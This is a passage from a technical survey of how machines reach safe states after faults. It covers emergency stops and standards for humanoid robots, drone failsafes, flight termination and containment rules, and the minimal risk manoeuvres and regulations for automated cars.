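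They tentatively compare the standing halt to stop category 1, but category 2 seems a better fit because the motors stay powered after the robot has stopped. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so a humanoid that responds to one by standing under power does not meet the usual rule. It would meet the rule if it sat down and power was then removed.

### Checking the worst case

The researchers broke the response time into six parts:

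| Part of the response | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller's cycle | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measurement and setting |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Coming to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Measurement from video |

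They give the worst case as about 1.1 seconds. The highest values add up to 1.12 seconds if the radio takes 39 milliseconds, its slowest ordinary time. But a message can arrive much later without triggering the watchdog, and the researchers describe the 192-millisecond limit as the upper bound for this step. With that limit, the total is 1.27 seconds.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed in the separation formula, covers 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. The light curtain has to be at least that distance, plus an allowance for a hand reaching through the beams, from the nearest place the robot can be. The cell is 1.5 metres across and 3 metres long. If the curtain were mounted at the edge of the cell and the robot could use all the floor, someone could walk in and reach the robot while it was still moving. Either the curtain has to stand well outside the cell or the robot has to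 keep to the far end. The researchers say their worst case justifies the position of the curtain, but they do not give the distance.

The robot may also be walking towards the opening. At half a metre per second, it could move up to 64 centimetres closer before it stopped. If it then fell over, it could reach further by about its own height.

The communication trials suggest that even 1.27 seconds may be too short. The researchers cut the link in four ways, three times each: by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind it or stopping the safety controller. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The researchers consider this consistent with the watchdog time plus the stopping time, but those add up to at most 1.19 seconds, or 1.21 with reception on the robot, and the slowest trial took slightly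 longer. If the extra time came from the robot's stopping movement, the full worst case would be about 1.36 seconds and the walking distance 2.2 metres.

Twelve trials without a fall are encouraging, but they can't exclude a fairly high failure rate. A robot that fell in 22 per cent of such stops would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 12. The paper also doesn't report results by gait phase, so the trials may have missed the moment in the stride when stopping is hardest.

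Their plan included people crossing the light curtain and pressing the button while the robot walked or handled the cube, with 20 to 30 trials for each situation. Beyond the timing figures, they report no results for these. They also left several other things for later work:

- how often the system stops the robot for no reason, and how much working time this costs;
- how many lost radio messages the link can tolerate before the watchdog stops the robot;
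- how the stopping distance changes with walking speed;
- the dangerous failure rate of the devices in this particular cell;
- how the balancing policy behaves after a fault, and how many of its faults automatic tests would detect.

Interrupting the robot while it is handling the cube may also leave the cube in an unknown position, which hardly matters with a one-inch cube but would matter with a car battery.

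### Whether the definitions or the evidence fall short

The Siemens researchers write that an active safe state "violates the fail-passive assumption" behind ISO 13849-1 and the European edition of IEC 60204-1. This fairly describes how most machines stop, but it overstates how much the standards restrict. IEC already recognised safe states that depend on continuous control in its 1997 draft of IEC 61508-4, and stop category 2 in IEC 60204-1 leaves the power on.

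The assumption does hold for emergency stops, and it affects which robots the standards cover. Prather and Keller found that standards for particular kinds of robot are written on the assumption that the base is fixed or naturally stable. The one exception they found was R15.08-1, an American standard for industrial mobile robots, which does not exclude legged machines. But the only cause of tipping it covers is a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base.

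An arm held under power after a category 2 stop can still go to a passive state, because its drive can cut the torque. A standing humanoid would fall if its torque were cut, so its balance control would need a dangerous failure rate low enough to control the whole risk by itself. The main gap is that nobody has established such a rate.

Better hardware would solve part of the problem, because a safety-rated computer with duplicate sensors could have a calculated PFH like any other controller. But Prather and Keller argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of instability, because a robot can fall with every component working, after too strong a push or a step onto a loose cable. They want developers to also measure how often the robot succeeds in particular situations, much as the car industry does under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. No standard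 test for a balance safety function existed when they wrote. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a trained monitor that estimates whether a stop would succeed from the robot's present state, but this estimate does not yet give certifiers a failure rate they can use.

A new definition of "safe state" would therefore change little. Certifiers need agreed tests that cover different floors, loads and points in the stride, and they need a decision about how many falls are acceptable.

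### The standards in preparation

The main project is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover road vehicles, aircraft, or robots that people ride, wear or steer entirely by remote control. It also leaves out certain hazards, such as explosive atmospheres and loads of molten metal.

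In June 2026 the document was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that national committees had begun to comment on it. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication around mid-2028. European standards bodies began a parallel adoption in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Part 1 covers only the robot. Rules on how far away to put a light curtain would naturally belong in a separate Part 2, on complete installations.

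According to the project proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standards are not enough because ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industry.

ISO 13482 covers service robots, such as those that work in homes, shops and hotels. Under its 2014 edition, designers should minimise the danger of overturning or falling after a failure or foreseeable misuse, but the stability tests it cites are for wheelchairs. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists a revision as a final draft in the approval phase, with conditions for physical contact between people and robots and more information on functional safety. The draft reached that phase in July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. A humanoid that works in both a factory and a hotel would come under two different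 standards.

The IEEE study group, which had more than 60 members, spent over a year looking for gaps in standards for humanoids, according to *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025). It recommended work on how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability and how they should interact with people, but it did not write a standard itself. For stability, it sketched six kinds of test. In one, testers push a standing robot and record the largest force it withstands. In another, they make the robot fall and record the impact and its final pose. Aaron Prather, who led the group, expected finished standards to take another 18 to 36 months, or until between March 2027 and September 2028.

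China may move faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry announced a week of public comment on plans for mandatory national standards. Two of them would cover the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids. So far these are plans to write standards, with no published rule on how a humanoid must stop.

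### A lawsuit over an emergency stop

Until such rules exist, manufacturers can largely decide what a humanoid's emergency stop does and whether anyone certifies it. In a dispute over this, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the humanoid maker in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

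The law firm DDG's summary of the complaint lists keeping a certified emergency-stop system among Gruendel's written recommendations. Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes further allegations that Figure AI dropped certification of the emergency stop and that employees stood close to the robots without reliable stop controls. According to KM Journal, Figure AI told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

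## Aircraft and drones: landing, returning or cutting the motors

An aircraft that loses power can fall from a much greater height than a humanoid robot, and no state in the air stays safe indefinitely. A plane has to keep moving forward for its wings to lift it, and without an engine it can only glide down. A multirotor drone can hover, but only while its motors and controller work and its battery lasts, so hovering is at most an intermediate safe state. Engineers can therefore only choose how the aircraft comes down. The options differ in how much of the aircraft has to work and in who may be underneath.

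### A drone's fallback actions

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* documents the fallback actions of a widely used open-source autopilot. The table lists them roughly in order of how much each one requires.

| Action | What must still work | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Motors, battery and a position estimate | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings |
| Return home | The same, plus a known home point and enough charge for the trip | Flies back, usually to land |
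| Land at once | Motors and a local position estimate | Comes down where it is |
| Descend | Motors and the sensors that keep it level | Comes down without knowing its position, so wind can carry it |
| Release a parachute | The release mechanism, and enough height for the canopy to open | Sinks slowly and drifts |
| Cut the motors | Only the means of switching them off | Falls |

The autopilot can start any of these actions without a radio link. For most faults, it first holds position for a few seconds to give the operator time to notice and take over. If two faults trigger different actions, the autopilot takes the more severe action. For example, a drone set to return if it loses contact with the remote control and to land if it loses contact with the ground station will land if it loses both.

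In PX4, disarming only stops the motors, while flight termination also sets every output to a preset value. Those outputs can fire a parachute or position a plane's control surfaces for a glide. Disarming alone therefore does not deploy a drone's parachute.

The operator can also cut the motors with a kill switch. The motors restart if the operator reverses the switch within five seconds, but a small drone dropped from 50 metres would typically hit the ground in under four seconds. Cutting the motors makes most sense when the drone is still on the ground, and PX4 cuts them automatically if a drone flips over during take-off.

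### What triggers them

When the drone loses the remote control's signal, it keeps following the last stick position until a timer runs out, so the timer has to be short. The drone then holds position in case the signal returns. If it doesn't, the drone takes the action its owner has chosen, such as returning or landing.

As the battery runs down, a drone using PX4's recommended setting warns its operator at the first charge threshold, returns at the second and lands wherever it is at the third. It also compares the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and turns back early if it is far away. Relying on this estimate of remaining time can cause a systematic failure. If the autopilot measures the battery itself and nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default, the early return never triggers and no warning appears.

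If an autonomous multirotor loses its position estimate, it returns, lands or simply descends, in that order of preference, depending on what information it still has. A fixed-wing drone cannot descend vertically, so it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the estimate recovers, and then descends.

The fourth trigger is a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. A basic geofence acts only after the drone has crossed the boundary. The code for PX4 version 2.0 adds an inner boundary, so the drone can stop or turn back before it reaches the outer one. The gap between the two has to be at least the braking distance. A drone flying at 12 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² needs 24 metres, plus a margin for a tailwind and position errors.

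An owner can set the outer boundary to trigger flight termination, which crashes the drone. PX4 disables this option by default because it is dangerous.

### Flying with a missing rotor

A quadcopter uses its four rotors to control its lift, its tilt forwards or backwards, its tilt to either side, and its heading. One pair of opposite rotors turns clockwise and the other pair anticlockwise, so their twisting effects on the body cancel out.

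If one of a quadcopter's rotors stops, the controller must slow the opposite rotor to keep the drone from tipping over. The other two rotors then carry most of the weight. They turn in the same direction, so nothing cancels their torque and the drone starts to spin. The controller stops trying to hold a heading and lets the spin speed up until air resistance balances the torque. It still controls the tilt by changing the rotor speeds in time with the rotation, so that each rotor pushes harder as it passes the side that needs to rise. It can also still control where the drone goes and how fast it descends.

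In *Mid-flight Propeller Failure Detection and Control of Propeller-deficient Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated quadcopter with a trained controller took off with one broken propeller and followed a change of destination. It spun at about 1 radian per second, or one turn every six seconds. *Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor* (2020) covers the loss of two opposite rotors and uses a 410-gram test drone.

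Recovering is harder if the drone has already begun to tumble. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes a controller for a quadcopter with one dead rotor. In over 95 per cent of simulated flights from random starting conditions, the controller recovered the quadcopter with a height loss of less than 10 metres, though a drone inspecting a roof may have less height than that to lose. The controller also recovered a real damaged quadcopter thrown into the air at random. Outdoor flights with onboard position estimates were left for later work.

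A drone may also need space to the side to recover from a rotor failure. The controller in *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) stabilised a quadcopter after the loss of one, two or three rotors, using the same settings each time and no information about which rotors had failed. After one rotor stopped, the drone overshot its intended position by up to 10 metres before coming back. That could take it into a wall or across a geofence.

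Other designs have to detect the failure first. PX4 can compare the current each motor draws with the current expected for its command. It treats a failed motor as failed for the rest of the flight, because switching the motor off may make its readings look normal again. Depending on the type of drone, it can then stop using only that motor or switch off the opposite one as well. If the battery fails, every rotor stops and none of these measures help.

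### Falling with and without a parachute

The kinetic energy of a falling drone is half its mass times the square of its speed. The illustrative figures in the table assume a 1.5-kilogram drone whose air resistance limits its fall to 20 metres per second. Its parachute takes 2.5 seconds to detect the fall and open, then slows the drone to 5 metres per second.

| How the drone comes down | Speed at impact | Energy |
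|---|---|---|
| Motors cut at 100 metres, no parachute | 20 m/s | 300 joules |
| Motors cut at 25 metres, parachute opens too late | 17 m/s | 210 joules |
| Motors cut at 100 metres, parachute opens | 5 m/s | 19 joules |
| Controlled landing | 1 m/s | Less than 1 joule |

US rules for flying small drones over people limit how severely a drone may injure someone it hits. For Category 2 flights, the online federal code, eCFR, requires any injury to be less severe than one caused by a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, or about 15 joules. eCFR's *§ 107.130 Category 3 operations* raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds, or 34 joules. Without a parachute, the example drone has 20 times the energy of the lower limit. With one, its energy falls between the two limits, and a canopy about a quarter larger would bring it below 15 joules. This comparison is rough because the limits concern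 injury, and a drone that crumples on impact transfers less energy than a rigid one. Both rules also forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

The drone falls about 25 metres before its parachute works, so the parachute is useless for much of a typical take-off and landing. PX4 can monitor the parachute system and, if it reports a fault, bring the drone home or land it while the motors still work.

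### Flight termination and the people below

Flight termination can stop a runaway drone from reaching a crowd several kilometres away, but only by bringing it down on whatever is nearby. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), uses a method called SORA to weigh these risks for flights that need a specific authorisation. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

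SORA divides the surroundings into zones. The drone normally stays in the "flight geography". A contingency volume surrounds this zone, and a drone that enters it has to turn back or land safely. If the drone leaves that volume, the operator or an automatic system should end the flight at once, so that the drone comes down within a strip called the ground risk buffer. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and the drone would reach it only if it flew away out of control.

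EASA extends the adjacent area as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, and at least 5 kilometres. At 30 metres per second this is 5.4 kilometres, so a runaway drone could come down anywhere in more than 90 square kilometres. Termination confines the crash to a much smaller area, but makes a crash there almost certain. Termination therefore protects people overall only if the operator has kept the buffer nearly empty. For this reason, the risk calculation uses the highest population density under the flight area and buffer, but the average density for the adjacent area, where a runaway drone's direction is random.

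A termination system that triggers by mistake can destroy a drone that was flying normally. EASA counts an unplanned termination as a loss of control, even if the drone is inside its permitted volume.

The guidance sets three levels of containment. At the low and medium levels, the drone should leave its operational volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours, and at the high level less than once in 10,000. An operator can instead show that certain single failures would not take the drone outside this volume. Once in 1,000 hours would be too high even for PL a, the lowest level for machinery. The rate can be acceptable for drones because most of those that leave their volume hit nobody. If such exits were the only danger, up to one in 1,000 of them could kill someone without the drone exceeding the overall target.

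At the medium and high levels, no single failure may take the drone beyond the buffer. A termination command from the main autopilot would not satisfy this rule if the drone had flown away because that autopilot failed. EASA suggests an independent termination system, a second flight controller that can end the flight, or a tether. In Britain, the CAA's containment rules, set out in *COR*, also allow a monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails. This resembles run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor can switch control to a trusted fallback.

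The required level of containment depends on how many people live or gather nearby. EASA gives the example of a 2.5-metre drone, in the third of six assurance levels, near an area with 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometre. Low containment is enough unless more than 40,000 people gather outdoors within a kilometre. A football match could therefore temporarily raise the requirement to medium.

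The buffer should normally be at least as wide as the maximum height of the flight, but this can be too narrow for a drone with a parachute. If the example drone loses power at 100 metres, its parachute opens after it has fallen 25 metres, and the remaining 75 metres take 15 seconds. In a wind of 8 metres per second, it drifts 120 metres, past the edge of a 100-metre buffer. Without a parachute, it would reach the ground in about 6.4 seconds and land less than 80 metres away, even if it had been flying at 12 metres per second. The parachute makes an impact much less dangerous but spreads the risk over a larger area. EASA therefore asks operators to allow for the wind when they set the buffer.

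CEN's European standard for termination systems, *Means to terminate flight, requirements, and verification* (2026), is nearly complete and went to a formal vote in April 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes five categories based on the population density below, with stricter limits where more people live and a ban on flights over large open-air gatherings. The FAA had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, which was still under government review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

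### An automatic landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for aircraft with people on board. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reported that the plane was carrying two pilots and no passengers.

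The cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet (about 7,000 metres), where people without extra oxygen can soon lose consciousness. The pilots put on oxygen masks, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the system switched itself on and the pilots chose to monitor it rather than take over, partly because flying conditions were complex. The plane landed just over half an hour after take-off, and nobody was hurt. Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* reported that the pilot had been incapacitated, but later accounts corrected this.

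The loss of pressure endangered the pilots but did not disable the aircraft. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, reported that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, so Autoland had working engines and controls. It also had a runway within reach and two conscious pilots who could have taken over if it had made a mistake. The emergency landing showed that the system could work in a real emergency, but one success cannot establish how often it would fail.

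An automated car's equivalent of this end state is a minimal risk condition, which the car can often reach by stopping at the roadside.

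## Road vehicles: how an automated car brings itself to a minimal risk condition

A car can stop within seconds almost anywhere, but where it stops may be dangerous. A driver travelling at 120 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 130 metres to stop. If a bend or a crest hides a stationary car until the driver is closer than that, braking alone will not prevent a crash. An automated car with a fault therefore has to control where it stops, which requires working brakes and usually working steering.

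### The condition and the manoeuvre

A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable condition that an automated vehicle reaches when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term comes from J3016, a document from the engineers' association SAE International that also defines the levels of driving automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) quotes an older wording, in which a user or the automated driving system brings the vehicle to this condition "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". That wording does not require the vehicle to stop, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the MRC as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the car to this condition.

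A car may need to reach a minimal risk condition even if nothing in it has broken. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists mechanical breakdown and failure of the driving system as possible reasons, along with a driver who ignores a request to take over and departure from the operational design domain. This domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. A car designed only for clear weather leaves its domain when thick fog comes down.

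Once the car is stationary with its parking brake on, it is fail-passive, but the manoeuvre that gets it there needs a fail-operational system. None of these definitions requires the lowest possible risk, despite the word "minimal", or sets a maximum level of risk.

### Who performs the fallback

At SAE Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person has to be ready to take over when the system alerts them. That person performs the fallback, either by continuing to drive or by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition (MRC). At Level 4, the automated driving system performs the fallback, and nobody on board needs to be able to drive. Level 5 works the same way, but without a restricted operational design domain.

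Level 3 cars may still be able to stop themselves. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which is a Level 3 feature. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the regulation requires the car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 120 kilometres per hour the car travels 333 metres in that time, so even a Level 3 car has to keep driving safely after it finds a problem.

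Handing over control can fail if the driver has too little time. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed in October 2026 that the car should go straight to a minimal risk condition in that case.

### From the fault to standstill

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the earliest dangerous event it could cause if no safety mechanism responded. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, so it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, and a steering fault accelerates it sideways at 2 m/s². If crossing the edge of the lane is the dangerous event, the interval is the 0.95 seconds the car takes to reach that edge.

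The backup steering has to act sooner than that, because the car is already moving sideways. If the backup can push back equally hard, it must take over within 0.67 seconds, by which point the car has used half the spare room. That time has to cover both detecting the fault and switching to the backup.

Stopping takes much longer. ISO 26262 calls the period from the reaction to a fault until the car reaches a safe state "emergency operation". During this period the car runs on whatever still works, and its designers have to justify how long it may do so.

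Now suppose the same car is travelling at 120 kilometres per hour, or 33.3 metres per second, and takes 0.5 seconds to detect a fault and switch to its backup. It covers 17 metres before it begins to brake. At a deceleration of 4 m/s², the braking distance is:

33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 139 metres

The car stops about 156 metres and 8.8 seconds after the fault. If the fault limits its braking to 2 m/s², it takes 294 metres and 17 seconds to stop.

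Braking harder would shorten the stop but could cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the driver of a car one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². That car stops with about 43 metres to spare if the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², but runs into it if the automated car brakes at 8 m/s². The European Commission's rules set a target of no more than 4.0 m/s² for a minimal risk manoeuvre and allow harder braking only after a severe failure.

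### In the lane, on the shoulder or farther on

The standard ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies minimal risk manoeuvres for light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and gives test procedures for the two simplest. In a straight stop (type 1), the car brakes without steering. In an in-lane stop (type 2), it also follows its lane. The table compares these with two that are more complex, using the car from the example above.

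| Where the car stops | What it has to sense | Steering | Distance and time from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Only its own speed | None | 156 m, 9 s |
| In its lane | The lane, or its position on a stored path | Small corrections | 156 m, 9 s |
| On the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind it, and whether the shoulder is clear | Two moves sideways | About 520 m, 27 s |
| At an exit 5 km ahead | Everything that normal driving requires | Full | 5 km, about 4 minutes |

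For the shoulder stop, the car starts in the second lane. It slows to 80 kilometres per hour at 2 m/s², takes five seconds for each move sideways and then brakes gently on the shoulder. If it has to wait 10 seconds for a gap in the traffic, it travels another 220 metres.

A straight stop is useful only on a fairly straight road. On a bend with a radius of one kilometre, the car in the example would cross the edge of its lane after about 42 metres. By the time it stopped, it would be some 12 metres to the side of the lane's centre, unless it hit a barrier or another car first. A lane stop avoids this, and the car can do it without detecting anything behind it, but it leaves the car stationary in traffic.

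A shoulder stop takes the car out of that danger but needs good rear-facing sensors. A car approaching from behind at 120 kilometres per hour gains 56 metres on one doing 80 during a five-second lane change. Without its rear sensors, the automated car could not tell whether the lane was clear. Driving on to an exit suits only a fault that has removed a backup but left normal driving intact, because a second fault could occur at any point in those four minutes.

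Some roads have no shoulder. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues study how road designers could provide safe harbours and emergency refuge lanes for automated vehicles. These would also help human drivers with a flat tyre, but adding them to an existing road network would take decades.

ISO 23793-1 does not cover how a car detects that it needs to stop. A car could therefore pass both tests and still fail to detect a fault that should trigger the manoeuvre.

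### What has to survive the fault

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup. If the electronics fail, the brake pedal still pushes fluid to the brakes and the steering wheel still turns the front wheels, though both need more effort. A driverless car may have the same pedal and wheel, but nobody to use them. Designers of Level 4 cars therefore typically duplicate four things:

- **Braking.** Two separate units can each build up brake pressure, and an electric parking brake can hold the car once it has stopped.
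- **Steering.** The steering motor has two sets of windings, each with its own electronics. If one fails, the other can still turn the wheels with reduced force.
- **Power.** Two supply circuits each have a battery, and a fast switch separates them so that a short circuit in one does not drain the other.
- **Computing.** A second computer, with access to some of the sensors, can take over. The main computer may also keep sending it an up-to-date path to a stopping place, so that it has something to follow if the main computer goes silent.

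These backups have to work together. A second steering motor doesn't help if it shares a fuse with the first, and a second computer can't find the shoulder if all the useful cameras are connected to the computer that failed.

ISO 26262 specifies how dependable such parts must be using automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D. Engineers score how badly a failure could injure someone (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where that could happen (up to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (up to 3). The maximum score on all three gives ASIL D, and each point below that lowers the result by one level.

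Removing the driver can raise the ASIL. Suppose a fault switches off lane guidance on a motorway. People could die, which scores 3, and cars are often on motorways, which scores 4. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel can easily correct the car's course, which scores 1 and gives ASIL B. With nobody driving, the last score rises to 3, which gives ASIL D.

Designers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two parts developed to ASIL B if they are sufficiently independent. As with the saw's two contactors, most of the risk can come from shared causes. Suppose each of two computers fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and a minimal risk manoeuvre takes 30 seconds. If one has failed, the other has about a 1 in 12 million chance of failing independently during the manoeuvre. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both computers, the car loses both at a rate of 10⁻⁷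 per hour, ten times the target that ISO 26262 suggests for ASIL D. The backup may also have failed unnoticed on an earlier trip, so the car has to test it before setting off.

### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area, on fixed routes between hubs, and in car parks. A vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving or if it reaches the edge of its operational design domain. After an accident, it must aim to perform one. Passengers must have a way to request the manoeuvre.

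The vehicle must stop in the "safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure" and warn its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights. It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. However, an operator on board or at a remote centre can ask a stopped vehicle to use its remaining working systems to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 kilometres per hour, so a stop in a traffic lane can be an intermediate state.

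"Possible" is open to interpretation here. If a car has lost its side cameras, the safest place it can reach may be its own lane, whereas an undamaged car could reach the shoulder. Under the performance requirements, manufacturers must allow for reduced braking or steering, but there is no matching provision for lost sensors.

The vehicle must record the reason, the position and the time to within a second, both when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre and when it reaches the minimal risk condition. Authorities could find out which cars stop in bad places by requesting these records and comparing the positions with a map.

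*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* left the definition and these requirements unchanged but added rules for automated valet parking, in preparation for lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle with this feature. The maximum speed is 30 kilometres per hour, and a car braking from that speed at 4 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. The car must go directly to an MRC if it recognises misuse or damage to itself. A brief positioning error that makes it appear to have left the car park is not a reason to stop.

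### UN Regulation No. 185

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving expected them to come into force about a month later (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The formal process for Regulation No. 185 is longer, and the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that are party to the underlying agreement six months to object in its notice of 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do.

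No. 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in use, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). A companion document, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

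The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs, in the spring of 2026 the drafters also replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in a table that both documents share. "Mitigated" is more accurate for a condition that only has to reduce risk, but it is also a weaker requirement than "minimal".

In the companion regulation, the same table has a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² beside the fallback, the same figure the EU uses. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists changes in June that refer to deceleration limits there. The changes also cover how the system responds to failures, which may be through fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or removing some automated functions. A manufacturer therefore has some freedom to choose its architecture but must defend it in the safety case.

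Manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to achieve a necessary mitigated risk condition, and the regulation describes four situations in which this applies. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE's April 2026 comments on this requirement. SAE reads it as not requiring a report when a vehicle achieves the condition in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. Under SAE's reading, manufacturers also do not have to report conflicts with other road users on the way to a successful stop.

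If SAE is right, a car that stops just inside a tunnel counts as a success for this purpose. Other reporting duties might not cover it either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, notes that the draft's thresholds for serious events include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. A car that blocks the tunnel for half an hour without hitting anyone would meet neither of these thresholds.

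The regulation's requirement on unreasonable disruption to traffic may also limit such stops. The British government proposed guidance to make clear that ordinary interactions, such as waiting to turn, do not violate this requirement. The guidance could also apply the requirement to stationary vehicles, but it will not be ready for adoption until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

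### Does the definition need a floor?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that J3016 should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. He proposes two terms. The "attainable" condition is the best that the automated driving system can achieve in its present state. The "expected" condition is what the system should achieve if it were working, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. The expected condition means stopping outside an active travel lane, unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

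If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard makes the road impassable, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane meets both standards. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car could still physically reach the shoulder, and it stays in the lane only because the driving system can't sense its surroundings. Stopping there may well be the right thing to do, but Smith counts it as a failure to reach the expected condition.

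Smith's best argument is that defining the MRC as whatever state a given system can achieve would eliminate SAE Level 3. Every system that can stop would achieve the MRC and therefore be Level 4, including a typical Level 3 car that stops in its lane when the driver does not respond. After Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets during a power cut in December 2025, Smith applied the same reasoning to cars waiting for remote help in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He says Level 3 is arguably the right classification for a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also regrets the likely change from "minimal" to "mitigated" in J3016.

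The AAMVA (2026), an association of North American vehicle administrators, made a similar request about the UN rules, asking for clear, testable criteria to separate Levels 3 and 4 and for common requirements on reaching an MRC.

One argument for a flexible definition is that roads and faults vary. BSI notes that the form of an MRC depends heavily on the operational design domain, and under J3016 it can also vary with the type and extent of the failure. Many city streets have parked cars along both sides and no shoulder, and a low-speed shuttle that stops where it is may endanger nobody. A strict minimum requirement could also encourage bad engineering. If stopping in the lane counts as a failure and stopping on the shoulder counts as a success, a manufacturer has a reason to let a car with impaired sensors try to cross a lane of fast traffic.

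Smith's proposal partly answers this objection, because he wants the damaged car to reduce risk as best it can and does not treat every failure as grounds for blame. The floor determines how people classify the stop afterwards, and the car's behaviour can remain flexible. It is less certain that manufacturers would keep the classification separate from the car's behaviour, since a recorded failure could matter in court or to a regulator.

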